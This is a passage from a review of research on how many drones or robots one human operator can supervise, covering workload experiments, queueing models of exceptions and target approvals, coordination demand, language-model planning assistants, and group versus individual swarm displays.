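An operator's swarm can shrink when drones fail and grow when others join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect people. They recruited 34 participants online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map. Each drone was red, blue, green or yellow, and one vanished between two and four seconds into the clip. After each clip, participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

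In the first study, 16 people watched between 4 and 20 drones, and the number either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. In the second, 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. To separate the effect of a change from the effect of swarm size, the researchers compared the results after each change with those for the same number of drones after no change.

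Small changes in the number of drones affected how hard the next clip felt. For example, if a clip of 12 drones followed one of 10 instead of another of 12, people would tend to rate it the same or slightly easier, as if the small increase had eased them in. If it followed one of 14, they would tend to rate it the same or slightly harder, which Hunt and colleagues call "workload residue". The easing-in effect appeared with increases of two and four drones, while the residue was clear only with decreases of two and weaker with decreases of four.

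Both effects disappeared when the number of drones changed by eight, and when it changed by 12 the ratings matched those for no change. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change shocks people into a mental reset.

Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on how often people named the right colour. With changes of eight, accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease, and the pattern seemed to persist with changes of 12. After a jump from 8 drones to 16, people therefore made more mistakes without reporting more workload than usual for 16. Software that relied on an operator's workload ratings to decide when to help would not detect these extra mistakes.

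The effects of small changes may have a simpler explanation than leftover strain. People who rate one clip after another may stay close to their last answer unless the new clip looks clearly different. Someone who rated a clip of 14 drones a 5 might also rate a clip of 12 a 5 out of habit. A change of eight drones is obvious enough to prompt a fresh judgement, which would explain why the effect disappeared at that size.

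The evidence for a reset is also weaker than it looks. In a preprint of the paper, Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level. The ratings showed the opposite, and the published version predicts the reset instead. Each version describes its hypothesis as supported. Both give averages with standard errors but no significance tests, and both call the results for small changes "modest". Participants described large increases as stressful or disorienting, but their ratings after each clip do not show this.

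Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add drones a few at a time and to use larger changes to clear the residue. The advice on larger changes makes sense for reductions, since removing eight drones at once left no residue and slightly improved accuracy. But adding eight at once lowered accuracy, so it would be a poor way to clear the residue.

They concede that the vanishing drone does not represent a real failure, which software could often flag. They also say that most monitoring can be automated, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Their participants gave no commands, so the experiment covers only monitoring, in very short bursts.

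### One button for 15 robots

Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, gave people one very simple command for controlling a group of robots. Eighteen participants sat beside an arena of 2.2 by 1.6 metres and tried to stop small, randomly wandering wheeled robots from driving out of it. Pressing the only button made all the moving robots turn on the spot for up to three seconds and set off in new directions. The arena always held 15 robots, but the number moving varied from 1 to 15. Each participant completed 24 trials of one, three or five minutes and answered six questions after each.

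Pressing the button is an O(1) command, but participants still found the task harder as more robots moved. They rated 15 robots, the largest number tested, as significantly harder than 11, but not significantly harder than 13. Their arousal (how stimulated or tense they felt) also rose with the number of robots. The number of robots had no significant effect on how pleasant they found the task.

The likely reason is that every robot could cause a failure on its own. At 0.2 metres per second, a robot can cross the shorter side of the arena in eight seconds. If each robot approaches an edge every 30 seconds on average, the participant has 30 seconds between decisions with one robot and two seconds with 15. A larger group therefore needs commands more often, as in the fan-out calculation for groups whose members each need help. The button also turns all the robots, so a press that saves one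 can send another towards the edge.

All 15 robots were always in view, so the increase came from how many were moving. Similarly, an operator with 100 drones on the map but only 20 in the air might face a workload closer to that of 20 drones than 100. The stationary robots may still have made the moving ones harder to pick out, and Kaduk and colleagues suspect that having to search for them affected how people experienced the task.

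Participants also found five-minute trials harder than shorter ones. Kaduk and colleagues say swarm size had an especially strong effect in the longest trials, but their test found no significant interaction between size and duration. They relied on questionnaires and did not report how many robots escaped, so it is unclear whether people failed at the task more often or just found it harder.

### Arousal and the sense of time

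Larger groups of robots can affect people who aren't controlling them. In *Investigating the effect of increasing robot group sizes on the human psychophysiological state*, Podevijn, Mathews and colleagues (2016) exposed 24 participants to groups of 1, 3 and 24 robots. They measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and asked participants how they felt. The number of robots significantly affected participants' state, and Kaduk and colleagues report that the larger groups raised self-reported arousal.

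A person can feel alert and still have attention to spare, so arousal is different from workload. If the sight of more robots raises an operator's heart rate, body sensors may overstate the workload of commanding a large swarm.

More robots can also make a task more absorbing. In the arena experiment, participants reported less "flow", or full absorption in an activity, with one moving robot than with most of the larger groups. Some of the added difficulty may therefore have been welcome, particularly for people who would otherwise have had too little to do.

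Swarm size may also change how fast time seems to pass. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2023) ran simple experiments with real robots in *Effects of Human-Swarm Interaction on Subjective Time Perception*. They used 1, 5 or 15 robots moving at 0.04 or 0.2 metres per second, according to *Does time fly when working with robots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. Time seemed to pass faster with more robots and more slowly when the robots were slow. The number of robots also affected people's judgements of how long the session had lasted.

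The 2024 experiment only partly repeated this result. Time seemed to pass more slowly with one moving robot than with several, but its perceived speed did not differ significantly among the larger numbers of robots. The number of moving robots did not affect participants' estimates of a trial's length in minutes.

A distorted sense of time could lower fan-out by making operators return to their groups too early or too late. The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether swarm size distorts operators' sense of time, but a timer on the screen would be an easy precaution.

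### Why some studies found no increase

Other researchers found that workload need not rise with swarm size. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, a master's thesis at Brigham Young University, Pendleton (2013) studied operators who influence many robots through a small set of inputs. Their workload stayed stable as the swarm grew but depended on the style of interaction. Kolling and colleagues compared selection with beacons and found that the number of commands stayed steady across swarm sizes. This is weaker evidence of stable workload, because people can think harder about the same number of commands.

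Hunt and colleagues cite *Biologically-inspired human-swarm interaction metrics* (Harriott, Seiffert and colleagues, 2014) for the opposing view that a larger swarm can raise workload even in simple monitoring tasks, because it exposes people to more small movements and interactions. Harriott and colleagues also proposed a measure that, according to Hussein and colleagues, tracks how much of its limited resources a swarm irreversibly uses up. This would complement workload ratings, since a swarm can waste its batteries while the operator feels comfortable.

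The table compares four of the experiments.

| Experiment | Vehicles | What people did | Effect of more vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podevijn and colleagues | 1, 3 or 24 real robots | Watched | Higher arousal |
| Kaduk and colleagues, 2024 | 1 to 15 moving robots | Used one button to keep every robot in an arena | Greater difficulty and arousal |
| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 simulated drones | Named the colour of a missing drone | Lower accuracy after large increases |
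| Kolling and colleagues | 50 to 200 simulated robots | Directed robots to collect information | Similar number of commands, lower scores |

Pendleton's results and the comparison of selection with beacons both suggest that the control method matters, but it cannot explain all of the difference. Kaduk and colleagues' button controlled every moving robot at once, and the task still became harder.

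The difference in swarm sizes is harder to rule out as an explanation. People may try to follow each robot when there are 10 and give up when there are 100, in which case workload would rise at first and then level off. Kaduk and colleagues found no levelling off in difficulty by 15 robots, and Kolling and colleagues tested no swarms smaller than 50. No experiment in the table covers both ranges with the same task, and the Fort Campbell results cannot substitute for one that does.

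The task seems to explain more. In the arena, a single robot could spoil the result, and in the clips, people had to notice a single drone. Kolling and colleagues' participants could do reasonably well without knowing what each robot was doing, because their score depended on how much information the whole swarm collected. Watching for individual failures takes more attention as the number of vehicles grows, but directing a group towards a shared result may not.

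This explanation does not fully account for Podevijn and colleagues' results, because their participants became more aroused without having to catch any failures. It also rests on comparisons between experiments that measured different things. A better test would give people the same swarm at several sizes and ask half of them to maximise the group's score and the other half to catch every failure. If the task is what matters, workload should rise much faster among the people trying to catch every failure.

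Making a swarm more autonomous does not guarantee a low workload either. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022), a review, lists autonomy and size as the two basic swarm characteristics known to affect mental workload. It adds that a semi-autonomous swarm still places considerable demands on people because they have to understand the information it sends back.

### How many vehicles a mission needs

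A mission may need more vehicles than an operator can comfortably watch. *Determining Effective Swarm Sizes for Multi-Job Type Missions* (Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many vehicles a swarm needs to search an area and deal with what it finds, such as fires and trapped people. When the swarm finds a job, a group of vehicles breaks off to do it and then returns. If too few vehicles are free, the swarm drops the job.

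In one example, the swarm crosses a grid of 10,000 cells containing 15 jobs, five of each type. The three types need 15, 5 and 10 vehicles. On average they last as long as the swarm takes to cross 2,500, 5,000 and 3,000 cells respectively. The swarm meets each type at a rate of 0.0005 jobs per cell. If it never dropped a job, the average number of vehicles at work would be:

$$0.0005 \times (2{,}500 \times 15 + 5{,}000 \times 5 + 3{,}000 \times 10) = 46.25$$

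The swarm needs more than 46 vehicles because jobs come at random, and several large ones may arrive close together. Chandarana and colleagues estimate how often a swarm of a given size would drop a job by adapting a formula from computing, where programs share a fixed amount of processing power. In their second example, with 5, 10 and 15 jobs of the three types, the average number of vehicles at work rises to almost 89.

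The average number of groups at work also doubles, from about five to almost 11. If an operator had to supervise each one, the second mission would slightly exceed the limit of ten groups in the earlier fan-out example. The model leaves out this supervision because the vehicles assign themselves to jobs. Hunt and colleagues cite the paper when they say that no single number of robots suits every operator, but the paper calculates how many vehicles the work requires, which can be more than a person can manage.

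People are poor at estimating how large a swarm a mission needs. *Swarm Size Planning Tool for Multi-Job Type Missions* (Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) found in user studies that a prediction-based planning tool cut the area missed to about a seventh and halved the cost. *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions* (Chandarana, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) tested a later version that people could also use during the mission. It helped them choose the swarm's size and understand the situation well enough to judge the swarm's performance.

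### Few experiments go beyond a few dozen vehicles

Reviews of the field do not settle how workload changes with swarm size. In *A meta-analysis of human-system interfaces in unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) swarm management*, Hocraffer and Nam (2017) analysed 27 papers and concluded that operators benefit from more autonomous swarms and from displays they can adapt to themselves and the mission. These design findings do not give a figure for how much workload each additional drone adds.

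Huttner and Friedrich report in *Current Challenges in Mission Planning Systems for UAVs* that Hocraffer and Nam recommended reducing how often operators switch between drones and between tasks. This fits the case for commanding drones in groups. Hocraffer and Nam also found very few guidelines that apply across different uses of swarms. Better control software keeps changing how much supervision a swarm needs, so a workload result from one system may not apply to the next.

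Huttner and Friedrich found 25 relevant papers from 2017 to 2023, including some on drones that do not form swarms. Most described early research, prototypes or experiments. Şiean, Grădinaru and colleagues (2023) covered only nine papers in *Opportunities and Challenges in Human-Swarm Interaction*, a narrower review of operators and drone swarms.

Very few controlled studies measure workload with more than a few dozen vehicles. Kolling and colleagues tested 200 simulated robots, but their evidence on effort is the number of commands operators gave. In a July 2026 paper, Hunt and colleagues studied swarms of up to 24 drones and described research on swarm size and workload as limited.

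Researchers cannot close this gap just by adding drones to the existing tasks. With 24 drones split equally among four colours, the missing drone is one of six of its colour, but with 200 it would be one of 50. Most people would then probably have to guess the colour, and would be right a quarter of the time. They might even report less workload than with 24 drones, because they had stopped trying to keep track.

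## Which demands still grow with the number of drones?

Even when a whole swarm follows a single order, any drone can still lose its link, get stuck, block another drone, or find something a person has to judge. Events that the automation cannot resolve and passes to the operator are called exceptions. If exceptions, approvals and coordination problems arise separately for each drone, they limit how many drones one person can manage, no matter how quickly that person can give orders.

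In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The drones chose which surfaces to inspect and planned their own paths, so a pilot could start the mission and leave them to it. But the researchers made satellite-positioning errors more likely in proportion to fleet size, and pilots sometimes had to fly an affected drone into the open by hand.

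With five drones, pilots had time to improve the plan by rerouting drones, but with 15 they mostly let the automation run and responded to alerts. Average workload rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale, and pilots knew less about the state of individual drones. Each drone also covered fewer inspection points, 32 on average instead of 40. However, the 15 drones together covered about 480 of the 532 points, so some drones may have run out of work.

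Xu and colleagues used the times they measured to estimate a fan-out of 10.6 drones per operator, which they call an upper bound because real drones would need more help. They set the error rate per drone themselves, so the experiment can't show that real exceptions grow in proportion to the fleet.

### The operator as the only cashier

Sycara and Lewis describe the operator as the server in a queue, like the only cashier in a shop, with requests from robots as the customers. Utilisation is the share of the operator's time that these requests take up:

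$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{N \times s}{T}$$

Here N is the number of drones, s is the number of seconds the operator spends on each exception, and T is the average number of seconds between exceptions for one drone.

Suppose each drone raises an exception every 20 minutes and each exception takes 15 seconds. With 80 drones, the operator has 20 minutes of work every 20 minutes, so utilisation is 100%. With 56 drones it is 70%, the level above which operators did worse in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. To keep utilisation at 70% with 200 drones, each drone would have to go about 71 minutes between exceptions. For small drones with 10 to 20 minutes of battery life, that is roughly one exception every four to seven flights.

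This is the fan-out formula rearranged, with T covering both the interaction time and the neglect time. But s and T now describe problems instead of orders, so giving orders to a whole group doesn't change them.

The result depends heavily on how long an exception takes. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites a study of off-road robot driving in which the average intervention lasted 161 seconds. At that length, seven drones would take up almost all the operator's time. For one person to supervise 200 drones at 70% utilisation, each drone would have to run for nearly 13 hours between exceptions.

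### Why queues build up before the operator is fully busy

An operator at 70% utilisation is free 30% of the time but cannot save that time for later. If four drones need help at once, the last waits for the other three, even if the previous ten minutes were quiet. The share of free time also determines how quickly the operator clears a backlog. If new exceptions keep arriving at the usual rate, one minute of backlogged work takes a little over three minutes to clear at 70% utilisation and ten minutes at 90%.

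If exceptions arrive at random, and most take less than 15 seconds but a few take much longer, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

$$\text{average wait} = s \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

where u is the utilisation. At 70% the wait is 35 seconds, and at 90% it is 135. If every exception took exactly 15 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise just as steeply.

This formula applies to drones that keep working while they wait for help and can raise further exceptions. A drone that hovers until it gets help raises no new exceptions, which keeps the queue shorter. Sycara and Lewis report that their team modelled both kinds of queue and found the second more realistic but harder to solve. The table compares the two queues for the example drones.

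| Drones | Utilisation by the formula | Average wait if drones carry on | Average wait if drones stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 15 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 56 | 70% | 35 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 64 | 80% | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 135 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 80 | 100% | Grows without limit | 95 seconds |

The last column looks better partly because idle drones create no new problems. About seven drones are idle at any moment in a swarm of 80, compared with about 20 in a swarm of 100, because the operator can keep only 80 working.

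All these figures assume that drones' problems occur independently. If a network failure stops 56 drones and the operator has to restart each one separately, 14 minutes of work arrive at once, and the average drone waits about seven minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, one such failure adds only about three percentage points to average utilisation, so an operator with an acceptable average can still be dangerously overloaded for a quarter of an hour. If restarting the network gets every drone working again, the failure counts as one exception.

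Nickerson and Skiena compare this with a call centre, where a local emergency can bring in more calls than the staff can answer, even though they could easily handle the usual number. If four vehicles need help at the same time and each intervention takes 161 seconds, the fourth goes unwatched for more than eight minutes.

Even predictable demands can bunch together. In simulations, vehicles followed routes with stretches, such as roundabouts, where an operator had to steer and could handle only one vehicle at a time. When these stretches made up 30% of the route, the fan-out formula gave a limit of 3.3 vehicles per operator. The simulated operator handled the equivalent of 2.8 vehicles when each had its own route and 2.3 when all shared one, because following vehicles kept reaching difficult stretches while the operator was busy.

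### Approving targets one by one or as a group

Decisions about targets also raise utilisation as the number of drones grows. Suppose each drone reports a possible target once an hour, and the operator needs 60 seconds to study the pictures, look for civilians and decide. Sixty drones would fill all of the operator's time, and 42 would fill 70% of it. With 200 drones, an operator who stayed at 70% would have 12.6 seconds for each decision.

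When an operator handles both exceptions and targets, the two loads add up. In these examples, each drone takes up 1.25% of the operator's time with exceptions and 1.67% with targets. The operator therefore reaches 70% at 24 drones, compared with 56 for exceptions alone or 42 for targets alone.

The number of decisions doesn't always rise with the number of drones. If an area contains 20 targets, sending 200 drones instead of 100 doesn't add any targets, but it may produce more false alarms, and several drones may report the same object. Software that merges duplicate reports can therefore save the operator a lot of work without making any decision about a target.

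Approving a group of drones at once also saves time, but it amounts to a decision on each drone only if the operator has examined every one or has checked a single fact that settles every case. For example, 20 drones may need approval to enter a zone that should be empty of people. If the operator has just confirmed that the zone is empty, a single approval is a decision about all 20.

Suppose software marks 20 vehicles scattered across a town as enemy trucks. The operator opens five of the pictures, finds no mistakes and approves all 20. If one of the 20 vehicles is an ambulance, a random check of five pictures has a 75% chance of missing it. The operator has judged how far to trust the software without checking the other 15 vehicles. Checking all 20 pictures for ten seconds each would take 200 seconds, whether the operator then approved them with one click or 20.

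Some cases fall in between. An operator who watched 20 vehicles leave a military base together has some evidence about each of them, but a civilian car may have joined the column since. An operator can also approve a rule in advance, such as attacking any launcher that fires from a marked area. Software then determines whether each object fits the rule. Commanders may have good reasons to work this way, but it means the operator decides on a category of targets rather than on each one.

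Designers of new systems often keep human approval while increasing the number of vehicles. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, with a human who approves consequential actions. Whether one person could approve them all depends on how often they arise. If each aircraft proposed one such action an hour and each action took 30 seconds to check, the operator would have 100 minutes of approvals every hour.

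### When helping one vehicle disturbs another

The work of handling exceptions and approvals grows steadily with the number of drones, as long as the operator can deal with each drone separately. The workload can grow faster when the drones depend on one another, such as when the operator times their attack by hand.

The Pittsburgh researchers who ran the search-and-rescue experiments, Wang and Lewis among them, extended the neglect-tolerance model to measure this. In the original model, the operator can spend a robot's whole neglect time on anything else. In the extended model, part of that time is "occupied", because the operator must spend it keeping other robots in step with the first. Coordination demand is the occupied share:

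$$\text{coordination demand} = \frac{\text{occupied time}}{\text{neglect time}}$$

Coordination demand runs from 0, when the robots are independent, to 1, when the operator has no free time. Suppose three drones carry a load together. The operator spends 10 seconds on one of them, which can then fly unattended for 110 seconds, but the operator must spend 44 of those seconds adjusting its two partners. Coordination demand is 44/110, or 0.4, and the team takes up 54 seconds of every 120. One operator can therefore manage two such teams, or six drones. If the drones were independent and each needed 10 seconds of every 120, the operator could manage 12.

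The researchers tested the measure by having 14 people push a box with two simulated robots. A push from either robot could turn the box, so people had to coordinate the two. When people steered by hand, coordination demand was 1, and nobody did any of a simple secondary matching task. When they set waypoints instead, they had some free time. Demand was higher when the robots were of different types, because their uneven pushes needed more correction.

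In a second experiment, 19 people searched a building with three robots that made maps and three that carried cameras. When software made each mapping robot follow a camera robot, coordination demand fell and people spent less time on control. But coordination demand did not predict how many victims people found. A low value could also be misleading, since one participant scored low partly by ignoring some of the robots.

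In the queue model, one exception can cause others when vehicles depend on each other. If half of all interventions disturb another drone enough to require a further intervention, each original exception leads to two interventions on average. That doubles the operator's work and halves the number of drones one operator can handle at 70% utilisation, from 56 to 28. If every intervention caused another, the work would never end, as when people steered the box-pushing robots by hand. Group software prevents this by coordinating the drones, but the problem can return when the software fails and the operator starts moving drones individually.

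### What could reduce the load

With 200 drones, the original example gives a utilisation of 250%. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce such a load, and each changes a different part of the model.

| Change | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Drones recover by themselves | Longer time between exceptions (T), but possibly more seconds for each one (s) |
| Software puts requests in a better order | Shorter average wait, same utilisation |
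| Operators share the requests | Lower utilisation for each operator |
| Extra help starts when the operator is busy | Lower s or higher T for a time |
| A language model drafts plans | Less time per command, plus time to check the plan |

Automatic recovery is the most direct solution, and most of the blockages at Fort Campbell seem to have cleared without the operator. To bring the operator's workload down from 250% to 70%, software would have to resolve 72% of exceptions. That is enough only if the remaining exceptions take no longer to handle, on average, than the ones it resolves. If the software resolves the easy ones, which took the operator 10 seconds each, the others must average about 28 seconds to give the original overall average of 15. The operator's workload would then still be 130%.

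### Putting the requests in order

Helping drones in a better order can get them moving sooner, but it doesn't reduce the operator's work. Suppose three drones need 60, 15 and 5 seconds of help, for a total of 80 seconds. If the operator helps them in that order, they wait an average of 45 seconds for help to begin, compared with just over 8 seconds if the operator goes from the shortest job to the longest. A 2006 workshop paper, *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, reports that a more elaborate version of this idea reduced downtime in simulation and let one person supervise more robots.

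People benefit less than such calculations predict. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, describes two experiments in which people searched for victims through robots' cameras and drove failed robots back onto their routes. In the first, 30 people supervised six robots with no alarms, with all alarms visible, or with one alarm at a time in order of arrival. Every failure was equally hard to fix, so the order should not have mattered.

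People who could see all the alarms took a total of 933 seconds to respond to failures, compared with 1,120 seconds when the software showed one alarm at a time and 1,210 seconds without alarms. Only the difference between all alarms and no alarms was statistically significant. The number of victims found did not differ significantly.

The second experiment used eight robots and failures that took different amounts of time to fix. Software that showed the shortest job first led to fewer wrongly marked victims and more fixed failures than software that showed the oldest first. But it did not clearly beat letting people choose from all the alarms. People who chose for themselves felt more frustrated and missed an average of 15 victims, compared with 13 for shortest-first and 11 for oldest-first. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) conclude in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*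 that software can effectively schedule an operator's attention. The evidence supports this insofar as shortest-first was never the worst option, although it did not bring the gain that queueing theory predicts.

One possible reason is that people switch tasks more efficiently when they choose the next one. Another is that software sends them to a distant robot, where they have to work out the new surroundings. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot and the next one selected. People who chose for themselves did not pick significantly closer robots than the oldest-first software did, which counts against that explanation.

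The shortest job may also be the wrong one to do first. Xu and colleagues suggest prioritizing combinations such as a low battery and lost positioning, which could make a drone crash while the operator handles several quick, harmless requests.

Operators can also choose how thoroughly to help. A 5-second fix that lasts 5 minutes takes more of the operator's time in the long run than a 15-second fix that lasts 20 minutes, but it gets a queue of stopped drones moving sooner. In a queue model that Sycara and Lewis describe, mixing quick and thorough help was never worse than always giving one kind.

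### Sharing the queue between operators

Adding a second operator halves each person's share of the work, and queueing theory suggests the two should share one queue. In the example at 70% utilisation, sharing would cut the average wait from 35 seconds to about 14, because neither operator would sit idle while the other had requests waiting.

In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) compared two ways for pairs of people to control 24 simulated search robots. Pairs in which each person controlled 12 robots searched slightly larger areas than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims. An operator who takes over an unfamiliar robot has to learn where it is and what it was doing, and the time this takes may have cancelled out the gain from sharing.

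### Help that depends on the operator's workload

If software helps all the time, the operator may have too little to do in quiet periods, so some researchers want it to help only when workload is high. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a drone-swarm system that shifted tasks between person and machine according to a live estimate of the operator's workload. In the queue model, shifting tasks to the machine lowers s or raises T during busy periods.

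*Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Abioye, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring an operator's workload by shining infrared light through the forehead to detect changes in blood oxygen in the brain. The researchers' display can replace individual drones and tasks with a heatmap, on which the operator assigns a cluster of drones to a cluster of tasks. They plan to make the display adapt to workload automatically, but they had not yet connected it to the sensor. They tried the sensor on one person, a member of their own team, and it detected signs of mental effort with both the heatmap and individual control. This is too little evidence to say that the system would reduce workload.

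A brain sensor may be unnecessary for detecting some kinds of overload, because the control software already tracks how many drones are waiting and for how long. The software could use this data to offer help before the operator feels overloaded. A sensor would be more useful for detecting effort that the queue data doesn't measure, such as a difficult decision about one target.

Nickerson and Skiena's more basic objection is that an adaptive system may take control away from people when their judgement is most valuable, because complex situations also bring high workload. They prefer to bring in more people from a shared pool. A sensible compromise would be to automate routine recovery during busy periods and leave decisions about targets to a person, although this would not reduce the approval workload.

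### Language-model assistants

Large language models can turn an operator's request into a plan for several drones. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one with ten drone operators and three simulated drones. When operators checked and corrected the model's plans, 94% of missions succeeded, and workload averaged 28 out of 100. When they wrote and debugged computer code by hand instead, 87% succeeded, with a workload of 71. The study provides little evidence of how much the model would help compared with drawing an area on a map.

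When operators didn't check the assistant's plans, success fell to 62%, often because a drone flew into a wind zone that appeared during the mission. The assistant therefore reduces the time needed to prepare a command but adds the task of approving its plans.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used with larger groups. In one simulation, a single operator supervised 40 robots that carried out 41 tasks in 11 minutes. The system checks a language model's plans against formal rules about the order of tasks, such as rescuing casualties before putting out minor fires. It also changes plans when something goes wrong, for example by sending a robot for water when it cannot find a fire extinguisher.

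In a study with 18 volunteers, the system reduced the average number of interventions from 3.49 to 0.79. Its effect on workload is less clear. The abstract reports a 49% drop in physiological stress, but the results section attributes that figure to questionnaire ratings and elsewhere gives drops of 11.5% in workload and 11.2% in stress. Without human checks, the average number of tasks completed fell from 98 to 57.

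Both teams relied partly on small language models, and stronger ones should make fewer planning mistakes. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 produced workable plans every time, while the small Qwen3-8B, which they used with real robots, did so 85% of the time. Better plans would need fewer corrections, but an operator who has to approve every plan would still need time to read it.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that turns one instruction into a mission for up to five drones and predicts how long the mission will take, but its developers tested it without human participants. The 40-robot simulation required 140 operations on the control screen, or one every 4.7 seconds. If the number of operations grew in proportion to the number of robots, an operator with 200 robots would have to perform about one every second.

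## What does an operator lose by treating the swarm as one unit?

An operator can deal promptly with every exception and still miss a drone that never raises one. Suppose 50 drones are searching a valley under a single command, and drone 31 has a faulty compass. It drifts 500 metres from its strip, towards a village. The software raises no alarm because the drone's battery and radio link are fine and nothing blocks its path. The operator's map shows the swarm as a single blue icon, meaning "searching", at the average position of all the drones. Drone 31's drift moves the icon by only 10 metres. In a swarm of 200, the icon would move 2.5 metres, less than the five-metre positioning error that the team at Fort Campbell had to allow for.

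Observability is how well an operator can see what an individual vehicle is doing, and directability is how well the operator can change it. With only the icon and a group command, the operator can barely observe or direct drone 31. An interface can also provide one ability without the other. On a map with 50 separate dots, the operator might spot drone 31 but have to recall the whole swarm to get it back. If the operator could command single drones but see only the icon, they would have no reason to pick drone 31.

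The survey *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) takes both terms from research by Matthew Johnson, who later co-supervised Perkins's dissertation on fan-out. Johnson adds predictability, which here means how well the operator can anticipate a drone's next action. According to the survey, Johnson also found that people need to pay more attention to human-machine collaboration as a system becomes more autonomous. One possible reason, as in the example of drone 31, is that the operator has less reason to check the map when the other 49 drones need less help.

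### Larger swarms leave less time for each drone

Perkins extended the fan-out model from robots commanded one at a time to robots commanded in groups, and describes the result as the first predictive model for group-based interaction. The extended model accurately captured performance under both kinds of command. Perkins concludes that an operator must use group command to control a large number of robots, but measurably loses the ability to observe and direct individual robots as the team grows.

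The earlier example shows how such a trade-off can arise. Each group of 20 drones needs 30 seconds of the operator's time every five minutes. Suppose the operator spends all the remaining time checking single drones, at three seconds each.

| Groups | Drones | Time left for checks in every five minutes | How often the operator can check each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 210 seconds | About every 4 minutes |
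| 5 | 100 | 150 seconds | Every 10 minutes |
| 7 | 140 | 90 seconds | About every 23 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | None | Never |

With 140 drones and batteries that last 10 to 20 minutes, many drones would land before the operator had looked at them. The group formula still gives a limit of 200 because it includes only the time spent on group commands.

Alerts could replace most of these checks. In an experiment in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems, and the robot occasionally got stuck. Without an alert, people were significantly slower to notice and help a stuck robot when it followed waypoints than when they steered it by hand. An alert with a sound and a flashing icon removed the difference.

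An alert works only for faults that the software can detect. It is easy to define when a drone has left its assigned strip, but harder to define when it is circling the wrong farmhouse. If the fault had affected drone 31's estimate of its own position, the drone would have reported that it was still in its strip, and a detailed map would have been as misleading as the icon. Showing more information about every drone can also make it harder for the operator to stay aware of the overall situation. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes this tension in explaining the behaviour of many drones to one person, and tests displays that trade detail against awareness of the situation. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of 55 papers, found very little design guidance.

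### What people notice on a group display

People often prefer displays that show the swarm as a whole. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones, first as black dots and then as a heat map coloured by drone density. Participants rated the heat map as more usable and more acceptable, and 79 of them preferred it for larger swarms, but they preferred the dots for detecting errors. Neither display was clearly better at making the swarm's behaviour transparent to the operator.

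The participants only gave opinions about the displays; none of them had to find a faulty drone. They also all saw the dots first, so they may have preferred the heat map partly because they had already watched a swarm once. Even so, they expected to lose sight of individual errors, as happens with drone 31. A heat map might show that drone as a faint patch over the village, but would probably hide a drone that strayed into its neighbours' strips.

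Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*. Each of the 56 participants supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones, and each group had to find the best of several sites and move there, twice. Half of the participants saw every drone, coloured by what it was doing. The other half saw one icon per group, with four panels that each grew brighter as more drones entered one stage of the decision.

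People who saw only the icons answered more questions about the situation correctly. They also chose slightly better sites, with an average value of 92 out of 100 versus 90, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups took part at different universities, so differences between the participants may explain some of the result.

Roundtree and colleagues give examples of the questions they asked operators, such as which groups were investigating a certain site and whether support for a site would fall. An operator could answer these correctly without knowing where any single drone was. The results are good evidence that hiding 800 individual drones can help a person understand four groups, but little evidence of whether that person would notice one drone going astray.

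*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) compares how people used the same two kinds of display. Those with the group icons inspected the possible sites significantly less often, perhaps because the icons gave them enough information or because they were less curious about details. Checking more often is not a reliable sign of better supervision. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (2020), people who inspected more sites were only slightly more successful, with a correlation of 0.14, and only when the drones depended on them to reach a decision.

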